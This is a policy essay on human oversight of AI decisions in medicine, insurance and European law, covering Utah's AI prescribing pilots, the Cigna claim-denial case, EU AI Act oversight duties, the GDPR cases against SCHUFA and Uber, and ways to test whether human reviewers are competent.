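Airport security software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Hospitals could copy this method by slipping mammograms with known outcomes into a radiologist's worklist.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a US hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The readers missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed only 12 per cent. Cases hidden in ordinary work therefore give a truer measure than separate test sessions, which make readers look better than they are.

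Hidden test cases measure skill much better than fitness on the day. A good reader who catches 80 per cent of cancers will fail one test in five, so a single miss is almost no evidence that the reader is unfit that day. If a clinic inserted one cancer for every 200 real examinations, someone who reads 5,000 a year would face 25 tests. A good reader would catch about 20, and one who had slipped to 60 per cent would catch about 15. Over a year, that difference is enough to raise a question about a reader's skill, but it will not identify a doctor who worked after a night without sleep.

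One hidden cancer in 200 would also roughly double the number of cancers a reader sees. Evans's results suggest that this would make readers more alert, but it might also lead them to call back more healthy women. Staff would have to find matching earlier images and make sure that no invented patient was sent a letter. The most useful hidden cases would be cancers that the AI scores low, since they test whether the doctor adds anything to the software. Some of those cancers will be invisible to everyone, so the hospital should first check that good readers can find them unaided.

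**Audits** use real patients and need no deception. US clinics must already compare positive mammograms with biopsy results, and inspectors check that each clinic has a system for doing so, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). This identifies false alarms quickly, but missed cancers may take two years to appear. Individual doctors also see few cancers. At MASAI's rates, a doctor who reads the minimum of 960 mammograms in two years will see scans from six or seven women with cancer, so the difference between catching 80 per cent and 60 per cent of the cancers is about one woman. Audits are therefore better for judging clinics and software than for judging individual doctors.

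Viewing software can easily log how long each image stays open, so a minimum reading time could catch a doctor who signs reports without looking. But some mammograms need little time, and a fixed minimum would be too easy to get round. A reader could leave an image on the screen without studying it, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. In one experiment reported in *ESR Essentials*, guidance from Europe's breast imaging society, readers took about as long with AI as without it (149 seconds against 146), so a sharp drop in a doctor's reading time after AI arrives would be a good reason to look closer.

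Of these measures, only limits on hours are aimed directly at tiredness. The US rule sets a minimum number of readings but no maximum, whereas pilots have legal limits on duty time. The best evidence from breast screening is less alarming than Mackworth's clock test would suggest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016 on a trial with about 1.2 million women in England, which tested having the second reader go through each batch of mammograms in the opposite order to the first. This meant that no woman's images came last for both readers, so it should have helped if readers flagged badly towards the end of a batch. It made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. The trial did not cover night shifts or emergency scans, where limits may matter more.

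A breast screening programme that adopted MASAI's method would save more than two-fifths of its reading time, and could use a little of that for breaks and hidden cases. This makes the usual objection to limits, that radiologists are scarce and patients would wait longer, much weaker in breast screening.

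## Clinician sign-off on AI prescriptions, therapy and insurance denials

Breast screening programmes that use AI still have a person read almost every mammogram. Utah is testing whether a state can gradually remove the clinician instead. In October 2026, Utah-based Nolla Health opened a service in which software diagnoses acne and writes the patient's first prescription. Illinois and California instead reserve certain acts in therapy and insurance denials for a licensed person, and have set no date or target for ending that requirement.

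### How Utah withdraws the doctor

A Nolla patient verifies their identity, answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The software may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

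Two earlier pilots cover only renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews drugs for chronic conditions. Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs for stable patients. The office sets out the stages of Legion's pilot in *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports Legion's targets.

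| | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) | Legion (psychiatric renewals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy gets the order | First 100 patients, by two physicians each | First 250 patients under the original terms | First 250 requests |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Long-term review | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample |
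| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | 95% | Measured, with no figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then 99% |

Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight. To advance, Nolla must also have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. If a severe adverse event occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

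The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out Doctronic's terms. The patient photographs a pill bottle or label, and the software checks a national prescription database for a more recent order. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines, and passes the case to a physician if they conflict or look complicated.

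Doctronic's list is much riskier than Nolla's, even though renewals sound safer than new prescriptions. It had 192 entries, including antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said in a letter that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was in place. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called for an immediate suspension. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason applies only to the first phase, and the board was worried mainly about what came later. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for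 physician oversight.

Doctronic's case for its software depends on what happens to patients without it. All but five of Utah's counties have areas that are short of primary care physicians, according to its proposal, and clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The fair comparison is therefore with a hurried clinic or a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets, not with a careful appointment. But about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

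### What agreement measures

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's five-month results. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They thought 31 per cent of the referrals were overcautious.

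Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals, and a physician would have held back about 65 of them. In the second phase, those 65 would reach the pharmacy before any physician saw them. The number falls to about 22 at the 97 per cent agreement rate that ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports after a second physician's review. In the early months, the worst disagreements carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the state, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

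Neither figure would meet Legion's first target of more than 98 per cent. That target may be too strict, because the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other.

A bigger problem is that an inattentive reviewer makes the software look better. A physician who approved everything without reading it would produce 100 per cent agreement, and the company would advance to lighter review. The Doctronic agreement refers to the company's "in-house" physicians, so the reviewers may also have an employer who wants them to agree. The state has brought in outside evaluators to check the reported data, which helps catch false reporting but may not reveal careless reading. Hidden test cases would reveal careless reading, because if the company had to mix in 20 clearly unsafe renewals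 and the physicians approved eight, the state would know how much weight to give their other approvals.

TechTarget notes that reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so even a careful physician could miss a kidney problem that the AI's questions didn't cover. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered requiring access to the patient's existing health record as a condition of the pilot, and the slides list better requirements on records among the later changes.

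### What 100 clean cases can prove

Suppose the physicians find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 cases. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of a clean run of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
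|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

After 500 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be six serious errors per 1,000 prescriptions. That rate is probably tolerable for acne cream, where a serious error is hard to make and usually means a rash, but it would be alarming for blood thinners. A state that wanted the same expected harm from both would need far more cases for blood thinners.

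The calculation assumes that reviewers spot every serious error. If they spot only half, the limits double, to about 6 per cent after 100 cases and 1.2 per cent after 500. That rate could be realistic, given the radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions. Nolla's use of two independent physicians is a sensible precaution. If each caught 70 per cent of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 91 per cent.

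It also assumes that cases are independent, but software tends to fail in patterns. It might mishandle every patient who takes a particular second drug. If one patient in 200 takes that drug, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 100 patients does, and an 8 per cent chance that none of the first 500 does. The software could then have a perfect record and still get every such case wrong. Updates can also introduce new errors, so a careful regulator would restart at least part of the count after a major update.

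Doctronic's original rule was weak in this respect because 250 patients spread across 192 drugs come to little more than one per drug. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances only after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement, although a rarely prescribed drug in a common group may still get little scrutiny.

Once a pilot reaches its last stage, a 10 per cent sample leaves nine patients in ten with no physician looking at their prescription. If serious errors are scattered at random, the company will on average make ten before one falls into the sample. Suppose it issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. The chance that a month's sample contains at least one of the two expected errors is

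1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent.

It rises to 92 per cent over a year, with 24 errors. The state can therefore learn from sampling that something is wrong with the software, but usually too late to protect the first patients. Reports of side effects may arrive sooner, and a company could find more errors by sampling unusual cases more heavily than routine ones.

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three more pilots that the state added in October, which could end human review of some care plans and medicines. The medical board's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

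### Therapy that only a licensee may give

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for some tasks, and the Act treats those tasks differently:

| Task | What the licensed professional must do |
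|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, reminders | Take full responsibility for the output |
| Preparing notes and records | Take full responsibility, and get written consent if the software records or transcribes the session |
| Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations | Review and approve them |
| Therapeutic conversation with the client | Hold it personally |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Not use AI for this |

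A therapist who lets a chatbot talk with clients would violate the Act even if the therapist watched and approved each message. Most presence requirements are less strict and let the machine do the work while a person supervises. AI-generated treatment plans need only the therapist's signature, and the Act does not specify how thoroughly the therapist must review them.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. It can investigate therapists and companies and, after a hearing, fine them up to $10,000 per violation. It will probably depend on complaints and advertisements to find violations, because an inspector cannot easily see who drafted a private message. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A person in distress who talks to a general-purpose chatbot may therefore get no protection,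 even though the conversation could be much like one the Act prohibits. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots relies instead on disclosure and limits on the use of personal information.

The evidence gives some support to both states. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to a therapy chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among Therabot users with depression had fallen by about half on average, much more than on the waiting list. Staff read the conversations afterward and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. These interventions suggest that someone should review the conversations. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, so it supports chatbots mainly for people who would otherwise get no treatment. Illinois could have allowed therapy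 chatbots on the condition that a licensee review every conversation within a day, but at present it does not.

### Denials that need a physician

Health insurers often refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary. California had long required a physician or another competent licensed professional to make such refusals. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, makes clear that AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must be competent in the clinical issues involved, and must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

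The law restricts only decisions against the patient, so an insurer may let software approve requests alone. Requiring a human for denials is a good choice, since a wrong denial may harm a patient's health while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The duty to consider the file is also stricter than a duty to sign. California's managed care and insurance regulators enforce the law, and can inspect the software and penalise the insurer. They cannot apply it to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

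Other states word this duty differently. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial, even in part, and lets its insurance commissioner audit their use. Nebraska's weaker version says AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, so an insurer might comply by having a person review it briefly.

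Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began a similar arrangement in six states in January 2026. Under its WISeR pilot, technology companies screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Their software can support an approval, but an appropriately licensed clinician must make any decision not to pay. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare can audit them and adjust their payments for quality, and a doctor may resubmit a refused request any number of times. However, the clinician who is supposed to check the software's work is working for a company that earns more when it refuses more. Requiring a licence doesn't address that conflict of interest, which Medicare could reduce by paying the companies a fixed fee.

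### 100 hours for 300,000 claims

ProPublica's 2023 investigation of Cigna, a large US insurer, showed how little a required signature can involve. Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two did not match, the system put the claim in a batch for a company doctor to deny. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent 1.2 seconds on each, on average. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 at a time without opening the files. The total comes to

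300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours. A doctor who works eight hours a day has about 320 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors working full time on this task.

A regulator could have found the problem from the number of denials alone. ProPublica reported that one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if the doctor had spent all 160 working hours on denials, that would have left fewer than ten seconds for each. Every insurer knows how many denials each of its doctors signs, and states could require insurers to publish those numbers.

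Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching and not AI, that it covered common, low-cost services, and that nobody went without treatment because of it, since patients had already received the care. The company has a point about the doctors, since one who looks only at the codes adds nothing to the software if a plan pays for a vitamin D test only with certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them. But the diagnosis may be missing by mistake, or the test may have been justified anyway, and a doctor would have to open the patient's file to find out. Patients were unlikely to correct such errors, since Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to appeal.

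Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, including an argument that a plan promising a decision by a medical director did not allow an algorithm to make it. The judge considered whether the allegations could support a case if true, and made no finding about how Cigna's doctors had behaved.

### Who answers for the signature

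A clinician who signs without reading the file cannot catch an error. The usual reply is that the signature still identifies a licensee whom the state can discipline, and that fear of discipline will make other licensees read. For prescriptions, the threat is real. In 2005 Christian Hageseth, a Colorado doctor, approved an antidepressant for a California student who had filled in an online questionnaire but whom he never spoke to. The student later killed himself, and in 2009 a California court sentenced Hageseth to nine months in jail. However, his offence was practising without a California licence, not reviewing the request carelessly. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the clinical president of Done, a telehealth company whose members could have monthly requests for the stimulant Adderall generated automatically. That case was about improper prescribing, but it involved a controlled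 drug and an executive who helped to run the scheme.

Examples from insurance are much harder to find and milder. Arizona's medical board once sent an advisory letter of concern to the medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, who had refused to authorise a gallbladder operation. A state appeal court held in 1997 that the board had the power to do so because the refusal was a medical decision. A doctor who signs thousands of denials a month has much less reason to fear a letter like that than an employer who wants the batch cleared.

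Utah has deliberately weakened the threat of discipline. Every prescription in its pilots goes out under the name and licence of a human physician. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing agency promised not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In its answers to the public, the office describes the licensing standards as "untouched". This is true only in the sense that the standards still exist, since the state has agreed not to enforce them against these providers. The waiver also seems to give physicians a reason not to review renewals, because a physician who reviews one and makes a mistake may lose the protection.

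A physician's name on each order may matter more for federal law, which Utah cannot waive. Federal misbranding rules require a licensed practitioner to prescribe, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. The name at least gives the appearance of compliance. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) examines what the agency's role should be.

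An injured patient can still sue, and the company is the more useful defendant. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, Medical Economics (2026) reports. Nolla's contract bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law quoted by TechTarget, found that Doctronic's contract leaves its accountability for injuries unclear. Utah could make the company answer for unreviewed prescriptions by putting the company's name on them and making its liability explicit. To make the physician answer instead, the state should delete the waiver and limit how many prescriptions can carry one physician's name.

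## Competent overseers in European AI and data law

California insurance law names the kind of professional who must make the decision to refuse a claim. The European Union's AI Act instead sets one general standard for the people who oversee "high-risk" AI, which includes software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police identify suspects. These people must be competent, but the Act does not define competence. The duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

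Until then, the main European rule on humans and automated decisions is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The rule restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. It does not apply if a human really takes part in the decision, so courts have had to find out what the human did.

### What the provider builds and whom the deployer assigns

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

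- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build human oversight measures into the product, tell the deployer what to put in place, or do both. For example, the developer of a hiring tool might add a button that restores a rejected applicant and instruct employers to read a sample of rejected applications each week.

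The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must tell people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

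These articles deal with authority and information better than most of the rules in earlier sections, but they are much weaker on fitness. Neither mentions sobriety, fatigue or workload, or requires anyone to test the overseer. Neither sets numerical limits on hours, as the rules for pilots do. "Support" might cover workload, since an employee who must check 400 applications an hour lacks it, but a court would have to interpret the word that way.

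A general standard can apply to both a bank and a hospital, though no single limit on hours or cases would suit both. But it gives inspectors little to measure and employers little to aim at. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists documentation of human oversight among the gaps in companies' preparations. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on complying with Article 14.

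The Act has one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. As with Nolla's two physicians, the second check helps most when the two people's mistakes are unrelated, and it adds nothing if the second person copies the first. The two are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because the software tends to pick out people who look alike and both checkers see the same two faces.

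The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are some of the most likely uses of the technology, and a false match there can lead to an arrest. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 still prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

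### Which duties apply now

A 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both articles. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
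| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |

Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, so Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not directly govern the supervisor of a Level 2 car or an airline pilot.

The high-risk rules will apply to a private system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design may therefore never have to appoint a competent overseer under the Act.

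The law also weakened the only AI Act duty on staff knowledge that already applied. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the old duty burdened companies, especially smaller ones, and did not suit all of them. That argument is fair for an office worker who drafts emails with a chatbot, but much weaker for someone who checks loan decisions. Once it applies, Article 26 will still require that person to be competent.

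### When a human changes the legal result

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

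Suppose a lender's software rejects an application and an employee clicks "confirm". Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if the employee's work counts as real involvement. Otherwise, the rejection is unlawful unless an exception covers it, and the applicant can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The lender therefore has a reason to employ someone to confirm the software's decisions, even if the confirmation is only a formality.

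Europe's data protection authorities saw this problem early. Their joint guidance required oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a company could try to put the human in a different organisation from the software, which is roughly what happened in the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

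The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), rejected that argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would be unable to explain it because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

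The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, and did not examine bank employees at work. Careful loan officers might also follow an accurate score nearly every time, so a high rate of agreement does not show that they are careless. But it does show that an applicant needs to see the reasoning behind the score, which was the issue in this case. The ruling also makes it harder for other companies that sell scores, such as developers of hiring software, to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to a customer.

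### What Uber's reviewers had done

The Amsterdam courts examined the human reviewers more directly. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, after its software flagged possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, Uber closed an account only when two employees of its risk team agreed. As described, this resembles the AI Act's rule for face matches. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber also said its protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

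The first court accepted that humans had made the decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises its reasons. Uber claimed that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account.

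The two courts reached opposite results on the same procedure, mainly because the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure worked. Uber failed to prove that real review took place, but the ruling does not prove that the reviewers did nothing. Uber could have used ordinary business records as evidence, such as the share of flagged drivers whom the reviewers cleared, the time they spent and their notes on individual cases.

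The court also ruled on a second case against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Between them, the judgments treated tasks such as assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, notes that the drivers won the right to most of the information they had asked for. Uber was slow to provide it, and in October 2023 a lower court found that it had not complied in the case of two drivers, with penalties of €584,000, according to their union, ADCU.

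Regulators can impose much larger penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions, according to OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026). The authority said a computer had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Uber denied this and said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

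In a collective claim in the Netherlands, WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. If the claim succeeds, adding a reviewer would be a poor remedy, because nobody can consider each ride carefully while a passenger waits. Uber would do better to explain the formula, let drivers challenge its results and have people check whether it treats groups of drivers fairly.

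### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

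The new wording puts into statute what the British regulator had already said in its guidance. The rules still apply to a decision that a human has merely "rubberstamped", and the reviewer must weigh the software's recommendation against the other available information. Neither the statute nor the guidance sets a minimum time per case or a test of the reviewer's skill.

More importantly, British companies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. Companies therefore have less reason to pretend that a human decided. The people affected have a weaker right to have a human make the initial decision, but they get a more honest account of who or what made it.

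### Can people do the task?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Ten of them concerned risk-assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare, which he chose because they were controversial, so the sample is not representative. He found three approaches to human oversight.

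| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override the software when it is right |
| Require "meaningful" oversight | 7 | None of the documents defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or do not improve decisions |

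Green then reviewed research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies call for. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

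He also shows how a court can set a requirement that is impossible to meet. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. If a score may never change a sentence, judges have no reason to use it.

The evidence is mixed. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Many of the other studies were laboratory experiments with members of the public, who may do worse than experienced staff or have less reason to try. Studies that score people on their predictions can also count a reasonable override as an error, since a judge may be considering something the software was never meant to predict.

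Newer experiments support Green's worry about bias. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran one for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their employers' interests ahead of fairness.

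Wilson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington, had 528 people choose job candidates online. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its preference about 90 per cent of the time. No real job depended on their choices, which may have made them less careful. But even a careful reviewer who sees one application at a time would struggle to detect discrimination, because each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. Someone has to compare results across hundreds of applicants to find it.

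A trial in Wisconsin gives a reason to keep a human involved. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation before deciding on bail. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but replacing the judge with the tool would have made the decisions worse. The tool was a simple scoring system, so the result is weak evidence about the best current AI.

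Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, a government agency justify in writing why it should use one at all and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would first run inexpensive experiments with members of the public, then test the staff who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the system after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan.

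The best part of this proposal is the burden of proof it places on whoever wants to use the system, as Europe's aviation regulator did with single-pilot flight. But it also protects existing human decisions, which may be worse and haven't been tested either. A small town could not afford a series of experiments for every product, so the provider could run the main experiments once, and each agency could then give its own staff a short test.

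### What the rules achieve anyway

Even if many overseers perform badly, Article 14 can improve the systems they work with. Without such a rule, a company could sell a hiring tool that deletes rejected applications before anyone reads them. A designer can also make it harder for a person to intervene, as Uber did with the silent one-second pause in its test car in Tempe. But some features meant to help overseers don't. In studies that Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", a regulator could reasonably ask the provider for test results as well as a list of features.

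The GDPR also gives affected people someone to appeal to. Hearing appeals is probably a better use of human attention than routine approval, because the person who hears an appeal already has a reason to suspect an error and can learn facts that the software never had. Green objects that people must first suffer the decision and then know how to challenge it, and many never will. The Uber drivers' challenge took years even with the support of a union and a campaign group. A short deadline for deciding appeals would help, especially for people who lose their income while they wait.

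Defenders can also argue that vague words such as "competence" will become stricter as standards bodies and regulators define them in more detail. The amended Act does provide for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. But so far the process has mostly produced delay. EU legislators cited late technical standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and weakened the literacy duty in the same law. A standard could also weaken the competence requirement if it let companies meet it with a certificate from an online course.

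### How to prove that an overseer is competent

The most obvious statistic is the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that the human changes, but a low rate alone proves nothing. The table shows three invented reviewers who each check 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| | Careful reviewer, good system | Careless reviewer, poor system | Random reviewer, good system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 10 | 100 | 10 |
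| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Right outputs the reviewer spoils | 5 | 5 | 99 |
| Override rate | 1.4% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 6 | 96 | 108 |

The careless reviewer leaves 16 times as many wrong decisions as the careful one, even though both have the same override rate. The random reviewer overrides most often and has the worst results. Green reports that European and British guidance treated very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision was really automated. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to investigate, but setting a target for it would encourage companies to change correct decisions just to look independent. Approval prompts in coding tools raise the same difficulty, since a programmer who approves everything may be careless or may have a very good tool.

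To interpret an override rate, a regulator needs to know how often the system is wrong. One way to find out is to have staff decide a random sample of cases before they see the system's output, then have a senior colleague settle the disagreements. Green cites evidence that deciding first also helps people use the system's advice better.

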